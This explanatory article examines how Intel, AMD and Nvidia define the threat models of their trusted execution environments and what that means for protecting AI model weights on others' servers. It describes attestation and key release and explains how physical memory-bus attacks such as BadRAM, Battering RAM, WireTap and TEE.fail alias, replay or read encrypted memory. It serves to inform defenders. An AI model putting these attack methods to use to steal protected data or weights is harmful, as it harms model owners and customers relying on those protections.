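# How Intel, AMD and Nvidia limit what their trusted execution environments promise, and what that means for protecting model weights

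## What does a trusted execution environment protect, and what is a threat model statement?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including the software of the company that runs it. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors, and Nvidia has added a matching mode to its data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. TEEs let people run sensitive work on computers they don't own. Researchers have broken TEEs several times in ways the vendors could not fix on chips already sold, and the vendors have sometimes replied that they never designed the product to stop that kind of attack. Whether that reply is fair depends on what the product does and how the vendor described its limits beforehand.

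Disk encryption protects files in storage, and protocols such as TLS, the encryption behind https, protect them as they cross a network. Neither protects data while a program is working on it, because the processor needs the unencrypted values. On a normal cloud server, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones, can read and write everything in their memory. Cloud companies restrain that power with background checks, access audits and network segmentation. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), points out that these are administrative controls and leave the machine's design unchanged. A trusted execution environment (TEE) changes the design by having the processor encrypt the protected memory with a key that the host never holds. The host is the operator's software and firmware on the server,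 which includes the hypervisor, host operating system and BIOS.

### Why model weights end up on other people's machines

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The simplest way for a developer to guard them is to keep them on its own servers and sell answers over the internet. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives three reasons to run the model elsewhere: to rent capacity from a cloud company without sharing the model with it, to place the model near its users so that it responds faster, and to install it on a customer's premises. According to an Nvidia reference architecture from June 2026, enterprises want to process their data inside environments they control, while the AI developer wants to keep exclusive control of the weights. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for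 Confidential AI Factories* calls theft by the infrastructure owner the biggest risk for model providers.

Encrypting the weights on disk doesn't protect them while the model is running, because running a model consists largely of multiplying its inputs by its weights. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is still too slow at this scale, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. So the weights must at some point be unencrypted inside hardware that someone else owns.

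The protection needed depends on who might try to steal the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for systems that must withstand attackers up to the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, the general name for work inside TEEs, at those two levels. Under RAND's conditions, auditors must have checked the code in the TEE, the encryption key must originate in the TEE and stay there, and the TEE must include protections against physical attacks. The last condition is a problem because physical attacks are what Intel and AMD most plainly decline to cover.

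### From enclaves to confidential GPUs

Intel's older product, SGX, protects only part of a program. The Hacker News explains that it isolates trusted code and data in an "enclave". MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* contrasts early TEEs of this type, which had little memory and needed purpose-built software, with newer ones that protect a whole virtual machine. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP take the newer approach, creating a confidential VM that runs ordinary software and hides it from the operator.

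In AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, a small security processor on the same piece of silicon as the main cores generates a separate key for each confidential VM. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts data leaving the processor package for the memory modules, while data in the processor's caches stays unencrypted. Encryption alone doesn't stop the host from giving the VM an old page or the wrong one, because the host still decides which physical page stands behind each address. AMD prevents this with a table that records which VM owns each page and the address where it belongs. The processor checks the table during memory accesses and raises a fault if something doesn't match. According to Asad and colleagues, a VM that reads a private page is therefore guaranteed to get either the value it last wrote or an exception. The guarantee is aimed at a malicious hypervisor, which has to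 go through the processor to reach memory. Someone with a probe on the memory wires can bypass the processor and its checks.

Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU, but *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) stresses that it cannot operate without a confidential VM on the main processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe the usual arrangement in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The GPU is not allowed to access the VM's private memory, so software in the VM encrypts the data and puts it in a shared buffer. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it internally. The mode is fast enough to use in practice. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, Nvidia reports a throughput loss of between 1 and 7.5 percent on a model with 397 billion parameters.

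For someone protecting model weights, the GPU's dependence on the confidential VM matters more than the speed. In this arrangement, the VM handles the weights unencrypted before it re-encrypts them for the GPU. An attacker who can read the VM's memory at that moment doesn't need to attack the GPU, so Intel's and AMD's exclusions apply even to a model owner who thinks of the purchase as an Nvidia product.

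### Attestation and key release

Memory encryption is of little use if the model owner sends the weights to a machine that only claims to have it. Attestation addresses this with a signed report that proves to a remote party what hardware, firmware and software the chip is running. In key release, a key server checks this report before sending the key that decrypts the weights.

The process starts with a measurement. While the host loads a confidential VM under SEV-SNP, the security processor computes a running hash, a short fingerprint, over each page of initial memory. Each step combines the previous fingerprint with the page's content, address, type and permissions, so changing one byte or reordering the pages changes the final value. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the VM's firmware, its operating system kernel, the kernel's settings and the starting state of the processor,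 but not files the VM mounts later or code it downloads.

Next, the running VM requests a signed report from the chip's security processor. The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions, various settings and 64 bytes chosen by the VM. The VM normally uses those bytes to commit to a fresh public key or to a random number that the key server has just sent, so that nobody can replay an old report. The chip derives its signing key from the current firmware versions and from secrets that AMD fuses into it during manufacture. According to Nvidia, a GPU in confidential mode also has a fused signing key, and the verifier examines evidence from both chips.

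The key server then follows a chain of certificates back to the vendor and checks the report's signature, which establishes only that the report came from a genuine chip. It then compares the report's contents with what the model owner expects: the right measurement, debugging switched off, and firmware no older than a set minimum. The verifier in Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* also rejects stale evidence, revoked certificates, disabled security features and any GPU in an unapproved state.

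The key server sends the weights' decryption key only at this point. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch, the server encrypts that key with the public key from the report, so only the VM that made the report can decrypt it. The VM has already copied in the encrypted weights, and it decrypts them inside protected memory.

Two weaknesses follow from this design. A report identifies the code that is running but doesn't show that the code is safe, so if the approved program has a bug that leaks weights, the program will still pass attestation. The more serious weakness is that attestation depends on the signing key staying secret. Someone who extracts the key from a single chip can sign a report describing a fully protected machine, and a key server that accepts that chip will send the weights' key to any machine the forger chooses. The forger never has to break into the server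 where the weights were running. Asad and colleagues describe how researchers chained firmware flaws in the first generation of SEV-SNP processors and recovered the secret from which the signing keys derive.

If the key server is in the model owner's account with the same cloud company, an intruder who takes over the administrator's login can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights, even though the TEE is working as designed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss two alternatives, a key server on the model owner's own hardware and one inside the TEE itself. Both are harder to engineer, and they read RAND's top two levels as effectively requiring the one inside the TEE.

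### The threat model statement

No vendor promises to stop every attack. A threat model statement is a vendor's published list of which attacks it designed a product to stop and which it did not. The vendor calls attacks of the second kind "out of scope", meaning that it does not promise to fix them. The label does not indicate whether an attack works.

Nertney and Mandakolathur give a short example of a threat model statement for Nvidia's GPUs. It covers software attacks, "basic physical attacks", attempts to roll software back to an older version, cryptographic attacks, and the replay of old data. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. Hardly anyone objects to excluding denial of service, since whoever controls the power supply can always switch the machine off, but a buyer needs to know which physical attacks count as "basic" and which as "sophisticated".

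A threat model statement also specifies who is trusted, and it may trust a company in one role but not in another. In the SEV-SNP model, as Asad and colleagues describe it, the customer trusts AMD and its own software, and trusts whoever physically keeps the server not to attack the silicon. It does not trust whoever runs the hypervisor. In a cloud, the same firm usually does both. Trusting that firm not to attack the silicon may be tolerable when it is a large cloud company with guarded buildings. Such trust is harder to accept when the server is on the premises of a model developer's customer, who might want the weights.

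### Bulletins, CVE numbers and flaws in silicon

Researchers who find an attack usually report it privately first and give the vendor time to respond. The vendor then responds publicly with a security bulletin. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, from January 2026, is a complete example. It summarizes the flaw, gives severity scores (3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale, 4.6 on a newer one), and lists the affected processors, the firmware that fixes each of them, and the dates on which AMD released it. It also lists the version numbers that an attestation report shows once the fix is in place. A key server needs those numbers to refuse unpatched machines, and AMD added them six weeks after first publishing the bulletin.

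That bulletin carries a CVE number, CVE-2025-29943. CVE numbers are the standard identifiers for vulnerabilities. Vendors often assign them for their own products, and AMD's *Security is a Priority* confirms that AMD is authorised to do so. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.0*, which the programme's board approved in 2024, gives the first opportunity to assign a number, or to decline, to the body whose remit fits best, often the vendor. The absence of a CVE number can therefore reflect the vendor's own view of what its product promised. It is weak evidence that a machine is safe, and a company that organises its patching around CVE numbers may never notice an attack that has none.

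Some flaws can't be patched because they are in the hardware. Vendors can update firmware and microcode, the layer of instructions inside a processor that controls how it carries out certain operations, but they can't change the circuits in chips that are already in servers. The memory encryption engine is one such circuit. In SEV-SNP it uses deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, and an observer can learn from the repetition. AMD warns in its support policy that some remedies may be available only in a newer product. One example is ciphertext hiding, which stops the host from reading even the encrypted form of a VM's memory. In its *SNPeek* bulletin, AMD describes this feature as introduced with its Zen 5 processors, so owners of older chips have to buy new ones to get it.

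### Four ways to answer a reported attack

The simplest response to a reported flaw is to accept it as a vulnerability and fix it. AMD did so with the January 2026 flaw, which let a malicious hypervisor flip an undocumented configuration bit and corrupt a confidential VM's stack pointer, the register that tracks where a program keeps its working data.

A vendor can also release mitigations for an attack that it says it had no obligation to fix. AMD's bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor, which holds the VM keys and signs the attestation reports. AMD placed the attack outside the SEV-SNP threat model but released mitigations as "defense-in-depth". Whether an attack is in scope doesn't indicate how severe it is. The bulletin lists no CVE number, though the consequences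 of this attack look far worse than those of the stack pointer flaw, which has one.

Sometimes the vendor leaves protection against an attack to software developers. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) covers side channels, which are leaks through indirect signs such as timing or cache use. A malicious hypervisor could exploit them through features for sharing cache and memory bandwidth among VMs. AMD called the techniques out of scope and recommended constant-time code, whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secret values.

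A vendor can also declare an attack out of scope and choose not to mitigate it. On 28 October 2025, researchers published an attack that reads encrypted traffic on the wires between a server processor and its DDR5 memory. The same day, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced that the company planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position, consistent with Intel's earlier statement that similar attacks were out of scope.

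Vendors' answers sometimes combine more than one type. Intel declined to issue a CVE number for Battering RAM, an earlier attack that uses an interposer (a circuit board between the processor and the memory module), but pointed customers to a memory-integrity mode on some newer processors that offers additional protection.

When AMD fixed the stack pointer flaw, and again when it hardened the security processor, it named a value in the attestation report that shows whether a machine has the update. A model owner's key server can check that value and withhold the weights' key from any machine without the update. The DDR5 bulletin lists no value to check, and a machine with an interposer on its memory bus can send the same valid report as a machine without one.

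## What did Intel and AMD promise before these attacks?

When researchers tapped the memory wires of Intel and AMD servers in 2025, both companies replied that they had excluded such attacks from their promised protections years earlier. Intel's *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks for Intel Confidential Computing* (2025) cited a technical paper from 2021, and AMD cited a table in the January 2020 white paper that introduced SEV-SNP. Intel's first SGX processors did defend against attacks on the memory wires, but Intel removed part of that defence when it brought SGX to large servers.

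### How the first SGX chips protected memory

Intel released SGX in 2015. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the circuit that protected its memory. Intel assumed an attacker who controls all the software on the machine and can read the memory modules, change their contents and put back old copies. SGX trusted only the inside of the processor, so its memory engine had to keep data secret and also provide integrity (assurance that nobody altered the data) and freshness (assurance that the processor reads back the latest value it wrote).

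Suppose a program gives a user three password guesses and stores the number remaining in one 64-byte block of memory. An attacker with access to the memory wires might want to read the number, change it, or put back a copy of the block from when the number was 3.

To hide the number, the engine encrypts the block in four 16-byte parts:

*ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(K; address, part, version)*

Here ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, AES is a standard cipher, and K is a secret key the processor generates at startup. The version is a counter that the engine increases each time it writes the block. If the program writes a 3, then a 2, then another 3, the two 3s have different versions and therefore different ciphertexts, so someone recording the traffic can't tell that the number has repeated.

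Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from changing the ciphertext, so the engine also stores a 56-bit authentication code, or tag, for each block. It computes the tag from the ciphertext, the address, the version and a secret key, and checks the tag by repeating the calculation when it reads the block back. An attacker who alters the block and guesses a tag has one chance in 2^56 of succeeding. After a wrong guess, the engine locks the memory controller and the machine hangs until someone restarts it. The restart creates new keys. Gueron estimated that forging a tag would take about two million years on average, even on a custom machine that restarted in a millisecond.

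A tag alone doesn't provide freshness. When the number was 3, the processor produced a valid ciphertext and tag. An attacker who recorded them, along with the version counter, could restore all three later. The engine prevents this with a tree of counters. It packs eight version counters into a block and gives that block its own tag, which depends on another counter one level higher. It groups the higher counters the same way, level by level, until the top level fits in 4 kilobytes inside the processor. Each write increases the counters on the path from the data to the top. If the attacker restores the old ciphertext, tag and version counter, the tag over the version counters no longer matches the counter above it. Restoring that counter as well only moves the mismatch up a level, and the attacker can't restore the top level because it never leaves the chip.

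The tree took up memory and slowed programs down. Programs could use only 96 of the protected region's 128 megabytes, enough for about 50 million model weights at two bytes each. Large language models have thousands of times as many. Checking one block could also require fetching six blocks from memory, although a small cache for counters usually reduced that number. Gueron measured slowdowns of 2.2 to 14 percent, with an average of 5.5 percent, on a benchmark with little other SGX overhead.

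Gueron wrote that even this design was not meant to hide which addresses a program wrote to, or when. Intel has therefore excluded leaks through memory access patterns from its promises for about as long as SGX has existed.

### What Intel removed for servers

Cloud customers wanted to put whole applications inside enclaves, on servers with more than one processor. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains how Intel adapted SGX to allow this. Adding a level to the counter tree multiplies the memory it covers by eight, but it also adds memory accesses and takes up more space. The Intel engineers described the choice as a trade-off between performance and security, and they removed the tree. An Intel support note gives the new design's memory limit as 512 gigabytes per processor, up from 256 megabytes.

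In place of the old engine, Intel used an encryption method called AES-XTS, which works on each 16-byte part of a block as follows:

*ciphertext = AES(K; data ⊕ T) ⊕ T*

The value T depends on the address and a second key. Only the data in the formula can change between writes to the same address, so the encryption is deterministic, like AMD's. If the password count goes from 3 to 2 and back to 3, someone recording the traffic can see that the first value has returned.

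Intel compares the method to a codebook in *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (2026). An attacker who records the ciphertext many times, and works out what some of it stood for, can build a dictionary for each 16-byte location. Software can make this harder by mixing random data into the block. Intel warns that adding random data only once just makes the dictionary larger. The program has to change the random data on every write, which takes extra storage. Sixteen bytes of model weights are hard to guess, so a dictionary is more useful against small values that recur, such as the intermediate steps of a calculation with a secret key.

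AES-XTS also has no tag. If the attacker changes the ciphertext, the processor decrypts it to random-looking bytes and passes them to the program without a warning. If the attacker restores the block saved when the count was 3, it decrypts correctly and the user has three more guesses.

Johnson and colleagues kept the protection against malicious software. They worried mainly about aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same physical location and the host uses one of them to bypass SGX's access checks. The server processors use a spare bit in the error-correcting memory to mark each block that SGX wrote. Ordinary software that reads a marked block gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If SGX reads a block that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. No circuit could detect two aliases that both lie inside the protected region,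 so trusted firmware checks for them at startup.

The paper ends its discussion of memory with a table comparing the two designs. According to the table, both protect confidentiality, integrity and freshness against software attacks. Against hardware attacks, neither protects integrity or freshness, and a footnote limits the protection of confidentiality to attackers who get the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. That covers a thief who pulls out a memory module, but not a device that stays on the memory bus and records every write.

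Intel made a different choice for the link between processors. Johnson and colleagues noted that this link runs outside the processor package and is "therefore open to attack", and Intel gave it encryption with integrity and replay protection. The memory wires also run outside the package. Intel evidently knew that someone could tamper with wires on a circuit board, and it seems to have treated memory differently because of the tree's overhead.

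Intel's 2025 reply was therefore accurate for SGX on servers, since the company had published the limits more than four years earlier. But it had also narrowed the promise while keeping the product's name. One of Intel's aims was for existing SGX programs to run on servers without modification, so a developer could move an enclave from a desktop to a server and lose freshness without changing any code. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi complain in *SecScale* (2024) that the larger-scale alternatives from Intel and other vendors lack key guarantees that SGX used to provide, notably replay protection.

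### The two integrity modes of TDX

TDX uses AES-XTS too. In Intel's first TDX white paper, every block of a confidential VM's memory also had a 28-bit tag. A later edition made the tag optional and described two modes.

In logical integrity mode, the processor keeps one ownership bit for each block of memory to record whether a confidential VM wrote it. If the host reads a block that a confidential VM wrote, it gets a fixed pattern. If the host overwrites the block, the bit changes and the VM's next read fails. This works against software because software has to go through the memory controller, which sets and checks the bit. Intel designed the mode to stop access by host software only.

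Cryptographic integrity mode adds the tag, which the processor computes from the ciphertext, the ownership bit, a secret key and a value that depends on the address. If someone alters the block in memory or on the wires, or replaces it with a block from another address or another VM, the check fails and the VM shuts down. The mode also gives better protection against Rowhammer, a software attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. But the tag contains no version counter, so an old block with its old tag still passes at its original address. The 28-bit tag is also easier to guess than SGX's original 56-bit one, since each guess has a one in 268 million chance of being right.

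An attacker on the memory wires who targets the block with the password count would get these results:

| Memory protection | Reads the block | Alters the block | Restores an old copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | Ciphertext changes with every write | A tag check fails and the machine locks | A tag check in the counter tree fails and the machine locks |
| AES-XTS alone (server SGX, TDX with logical integrity) | Ciphertext repeats when the value repeats | The program gets random-looking data | The program accepts the old value |
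| AES-XTS with a tag (TDX with cryptographic integrity) | Ciphertext repeats when the value repeats | A tag check fails and the VM shuts down | The program accepts the old value |

Intel stores the tag in the spare space of error-correcting memory, which leaves less room for correcting errors and makes the server less reliable. Not every processor offers the mode. In its 2025 statement, Intel names the fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 with P-cores. A model owner can find out which mode a server uses from the certificates behind Intel's attestation.

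Intel has always excluded physical replay from the attacks TDX is meant to stop. Its position on other physical attacks is less clear. The first white paper said TDX offered some defence against "limited forms" of physical attack, including "capturing, modifying, relocating, splicing, and aliasing memory contents". The later edition kept that sentence, even though the new logical mode has no tag that could reveal a modified block. That edition also described a "hardware adversary", such as a technician at the cloud company who hooks into the DDR bus, the wires between processor and memory. In a table of hardware attacks, Intel marked plaintext data extraction as mitigated by TDX. In a blog post, Intel's Kodalapura listed protection against simple physical attacks "such as memory probing" among TDX's objectives.

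Intel released the first version of its memory-protection paper in November 2025, the month after researchers published the DDR5 attack. For physical attacks, Intel rated confidentiality "Partial" in both modes, with the same condition that the attacker gets the ciphertext only once. It rated integrity "No" in logical mode and "Partial" in cryptographic mode, and freshness "No" in both.

A TDX customer who relied on the white paper had some reason to think that a probe on the memory bus could not extract data. Intel could fairly answer that the white paper warned that TDX doesn't prevent all hardware attacks, and that the 2021 paper had already explained the weakness of AES-XTS. But the 2021 paper is about SGX, so the customer would have had to know that TDX used the same encryption to see that the weakness applied to it too. Intel's promise of confidentiality is narrower in the November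 table than in the white paper.

### The host in AMD's 2020 white paper

AMD's *Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* (2020) treats not only the hypervisor but everything else outside AMD's chip and the customer's own VM as potentially malicious. This includes the BIOS, device drivers, other VMs and plug-in devices, which AMD assumes may work together.

This was a broader promise about host software than AMD had made before. AMD designed the first version of SEV (2016) and SEV-ES (2017) for a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, meaning that the cloud company isn't trying to attack its customers, but its software may have bugs that someone else could exploit. SEV encrypted a VM's memory, and SEV-ES also encrypted the contents of its registers when the VM paused. Neither stopped a hostile hypervisor from putting old data back into the VM's memory. SEV-SNP (2020) added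 that protection through the ownership table, which AMD calls the Reverse Map Table.

The white paper opens with a disclaimer that each description is "a goal that AMD strived to achieve", not a guarantee, and that actual products may differ. Yet a few pages later, AMD repeatedly uses the word "guarantee" for the rule that a VM must read back the value it last wrote. Customers can use the paper to learn what AMD intended to build, but AMD does not offer it as a warranty.

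### What the threat table covers

AMD's bulletins refer to Table 1 of the white paper, which lists threats with an example of each. The table shows whether SEV, SEV-ES and SEV-SNP each mitigate the threat, offer mitigation as an option, or do not mitigate it.

AMD designed SEV-SNP to prevent memory aliasing, one of the threats it lists. Its example is mapping two of a VM's pages to the same physical page, which a hypervisor can do by editing its address tables. The Reverse Map Table blocks this. AMD also lists a related threat, re-mapping, in which the hypervisor switches the physical page behind an address. To prevent that, the VM has to approve each page before using it, and the processor cancels the approval when the hypervisor reassigns the page.

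These defences work on addresses inside the processor, but someone with access to the motherboard can create an alias between the processor and the memory chips. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* placed such an attack out of scope and cited the same table. That is consistent with AMD's example, but a customer who only looked up "memory aliasing" would have found it among the threats that SEV-SNP addresses.

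The table has two rows on physical access. "Offline DRAM analysis" covers cold boot attacks, in which a thief reads what remains in the memory chips after the machine stops. Encryption can block these because the thief gets only one copy of the ciphertext. "Active DRAM corruption" covers manipulating the DDR bus while the VM is running, and AMD doesn't defend against it. In the accompanying text, AMD explains that such "on-line DRAM integrity attacks" are very complex and need "a significant level of local access and resources".

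This wording is about integrity and corruption. A device that only records bus traffic corrupts nothing, and it isn't offline either. AMD's bulletin on the DDR5 attack describes a loss of confidentiality in a running system, which doesn't exactly match either row of the table. AMD had stated a wider exclusion in its slides *Confidential Computing with AMD SEV-SNP* (Singh, 2021), which ruled out "attacking voltage/data buses while system is running". That covers a device that only records. There is little doubt that AMD meant to exclude such devices, but the table it cites is less explicit than the slides.

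AMD was more direct about side channels, stating in the white paper that architectural side channels, such as leaks through the caches, are "not specifically prevented by any hardware means". AMD's example is PRIME+PROBE, in which an attacker fills a cache with data and then measures which parts the VM has displaced. According to AMD, sensitive code such as cryptographic libraries "should be written in a way which helps prevent such attacks". Software developers have therefore been responsible for cache attacks since before the first SEV-SNP chips went on sale in 2021. AMD did include optional protection against one kind of side channel, in which the hypervisor manipulates the processor's predictions about which instruction comes next.

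The table also lists page-level side channels, in which the hypervisor follows a VM's memory accesses through the address tables it manages. Singh's slides confirm that SEV-SNP doesn't protect against leaks from page faults. Another row covers performance counters, which record events inside the processor and can help an attacker identify the program in a VM. AMD called this fingerprinting and didn't address it, reasoning that a customer's data is usually more sensitive than the identity of the software. It said later versions might offer some protection. A model owner would probably agree, since weights are data, but might still want to keep the model's design secret.

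One weakness has no row in the table. The hypervisor could collect a VM's ciphertext and watch for repeats without touching the hardware. The Reverse Map Table checks every write but not the hypervisor's reads, because AMD relied on encryption to keep the data secret. The white paper says that identical data at different addresses encrypts differently, but it doesn't mention that writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. AMD later added ciphertext hiding to fix this weakness on newer processors.

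### Changes since publication

AMD has not replaced its text. The document's record still shows a release date of January 2020, and in August 2026 AMD's SEV page still listed that edition beside much newer specifications. AMD also still relies on it. In *TDXRay*, a bulletin on tracing a VM's memory accesses, AMD again called the side channels out of scope under the published threat model.

AMD has updated its processors more than it has updated the paper. Asad and colleagues report that, in response to an earlier aliasing attack, current firmware checks for memory aliases when the machine starts and records the check in the attestation report. They take this as a sign that AMD has begun to exclude fewer physical attacks. AMD's SEV page also lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" for the EPYC 9006 generation, without naming the attacks. Those chips may have protections beyond the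 2020 table, but owners can't tell from the page which rows have changed.

Intel has been more active in republishing and revising its documents. Johnson and colleagues reposted their 2021 paper on a preprint server in July 2025, about three months before Intel cited it in response to the interposer attacks. Intel last updated its TDX overview in June 2025, according to its documentation page. In April 2026, Intel revised the definitions of encryption keys in its memory-protection paper but did not change the ratings for physical attacks.

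## Why do the vendors exclude attacks on the memory bus?

Intel and AMD gave different reasons for excluding attacks on the memory bus. Intel's engineers wanted to avoid the counter tree's slowdown and memory use. AMD argued that attacks on a running machine's memory needed local access and considerable resources.

AMD's view of the resources needed for these attacks was reasonable at the time. *Breaking Trusted Execution Environments via Memory Bus Interposition* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) cites a 2020 paper that put the cost of a setup for tapping a memory bus at around $170,000. Between December 2024 and September 2026, academic teams published five attacks on server memory that cost between $10 and about $1,000 each. All five still require someone to handle the server or its memory modules, so they weaken AMD's argument about money more than its argument about access.

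Confidential computing has covered some physical attacks, although Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says its threat models have always excluded them. Gueron designed the first SGX memory engine to withstand an attacker who could read and change the memory modules, and AMD lists cold boot attacks among those that SEV-SNP prevents. Neither promise covers the five attacks, which target running servers that have no counter tree.

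### BadRAM, which AMD fixed

Each memory module carries a small chip that reports the module's capacity when the computer starts. In BadRAM, disclosed in December 2024, the attacker changes that chip so that it reports a larger capacity than the module has.

Suppose a memory module has eight locations, numbered 0 to 7, but reports that it has sixteen. The processor then uses addresses 0 to 15, and the module ignores the extra bit, so addresses 3 and 11 lead to the same location. If a confidential VM owns address 3, AMD's ownership table stops the host from writing there, but it treats address 11 as a different location. The host can therefore copy the VM's ciphertext through address 11 and write the old copy back later. This breaks AMD's promise that a VM would always read the value it last wrote.

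The attacker needs access to the memory module once, and SecurityWeek puts the cost of the equipment at $10. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, the attack mainly affects AMD's Epyc processors. It lets an attacker replay encrypted data and manipulate attestation under SEV-SNP, so an altered VM can still look like the approved one. On SGX and TDX, the attacker learns only metadata, such as the pattern of writes. Intel's server chips already checked for memory aliases at startup and marked each protected block in memory, two defences that Johnson and colleagues described in 2021.

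AMD accepted BadRAM as a vulnerability. It published bulletin AMD-SB-3015, assigned the number CVE-2024-21944 and released a firmware fix. *Rogue Memory*, by the BadRAM researchers, explains that AMD's trusted firmware now validates the module's description during startup, much as Intel's does. It adds that memory encryption with integrity and freshness, as in the first SGX chips, would almost entirely remove the risk.

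### Battering RAM, which AMD did not fix

A startup check can detect an alias only if it already exists. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, working with colleagues in Lübeck on the AMD part, built an interposer that creates one after startup. They reported the attack, Battering RAM, to the vendors in February 2025 and disclosed it publicly on 30 September.

The interposer sits between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. At first it transmits every signal unchanged and passes the startup check. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. According to the researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), this lets the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory. The interposer costs $50 according to SecurityWeek, and less than 50 euros according to KU Leuven. The attacker must both install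 the interposer and control the host's software.

On SGX servers, the attack gives the attacker full read and write access to protected memory, as Intel acknowledged. An alias reaches only ciphertext, but a server processor encrypts all SGX memory with one key, which every enclave shares. An attacker can therefore save the ciphertext from a victim's page, wait until the processor assigns that address to the attacker's own enclave, and put the ciphertext back. Because the key and the address both match, the processor decrypts the victim's data for the attacker's program.

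SEV-SNP gives each VM its own key, which prevents that trick, but it cannot recognise old data. Battering RAM therefore restores much of what BadRAM could do before AMD's fix. In its bulletin, AMD-SB-3024, AMD described a potential loss of confidentiality and integrity. It said it would release no mitigations because the attack was outside its published threat model.

AMD fixed one physical aliasing attack but declined to fix another with a similar result, probably partly for technical reasons. A memory module that reports too large a size does so every time the machine starts, so firmware can check for it. An interposer is harder to detect because it can pass addresses through unchanged during any test and alias them afterwards.

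BadRAM can also reasonably be seen as falling within AMD's own threat model. AMD's white paper treats the BIOS as potentially malicious, and the BIOS normally reads the memory module's description and sets up memory accordingly. A design that distrusts the BIOS should not rely on a figure that the BIOS could misreport, even if nobody has touched the module. On this view, BadRAM exposed a gap in AMD's defence against host software, and physical tampering was only one way to reach it. The argument does not extend to Battering RAM, which an attacker cannot carry out from the BIOS alone.

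But AMD did not offer that argument in the later bulletin. It cited its table of threats, which says that SEV-SNP prevents memory aliasing but not active corruption of memory. Both attacks involve aliasing and corruption. AMD has also released firmware for attacks it considered out of scope, as it did when it hardened its security processor in 2026, so scope alone can't explain why it released none for Battering RAM. More likely, AMD had no firmware change that would work.

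Since BadRAM, attestation reports from AMD servers have recorded whether the firmware completed its alias check. But a Battering RAM interposer can introduce an alias after the check is complete. A model owner whose key server requires the check is therefore protected against BadRAM but not against Battering RAM.

### How repeated ciphertext reveals a secret

WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed in autumn 2025, breaks confidentiality without changing anything in memory. Its interposer records the encrypted traffic on a DDR4 bus, and the attacker looks for repeated ciphertext. Keysight puts the cost of the interposers in Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000, with WireTap's the more expensive.

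The method works because server memory encryption is deterministic. Suppose a program uses a secret number whose binary digits are 11 01 11 00. It processes two digits at a time. At each step it picks one of four values from a table and copies it to the same place in memory, where the processor encrypts it:

| Secret digits | Value copied | Ciphertext on the bus begins |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | A | 7c |
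| 01 | B | e1 |
| 10 | C | 05 |
| 11 | D | 9f |

The interposer records the encrypted values 9f, e1, 9f, 7c. An attacker with a table matching each encrypted value to its plaintext can read the secret without learning the encryption key. The attacker can build this table by watching the same memory location while the program handles values the attacker already knows.

Even without the labels, an attacker can learn a lot from the repeats. There are only 24 ways to match four ciphertexts to four values, and the attacker can try them all. If the program processed five digits at a time, it would use 32 values, and there would be about 2.6 × 10^35 possible matches. The attacker would then need to identify the entries instead of trying every match.

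Constant-time code doesn't prevent this. A programmer can make the program read all four table entries every time, so that neither the timing nor the addresses show which one it uses. But the program must still store the chosen value in memory, where an attacker can identify it from its ciphertext.

Software could exploit the same weakness before anyone used a cheap interposer. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck, Luca Wilke showed that monitoring deterministic ciphertext for changes reveals information about the underlying data. AMD's ciphertext hiding now prevents the host from doing this on Zen 5 processors, but it does not stop a probe attached to the memory bus.

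Intel responded to WireTap by saying that AES-XTS, its method of memory encryption, cannot protect against such attacks. With no patch coming, eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* advised companies to restrict physical access to their SGX servers. That is sensible advice for a company that runs its own machines, but it does little for a customer who bought SGX to avoid having to trust the company running the servers.

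### TEE.fail on current servers

WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, which Intel's and AMD's newer servers don't use. On 28 October 2025, most of the WireTap team published TEE.fail, an attack that reads DDR5 traffic. They tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. They report that a hobbyist could assemble the equipment for under $1,000, largely from secondhand parts.

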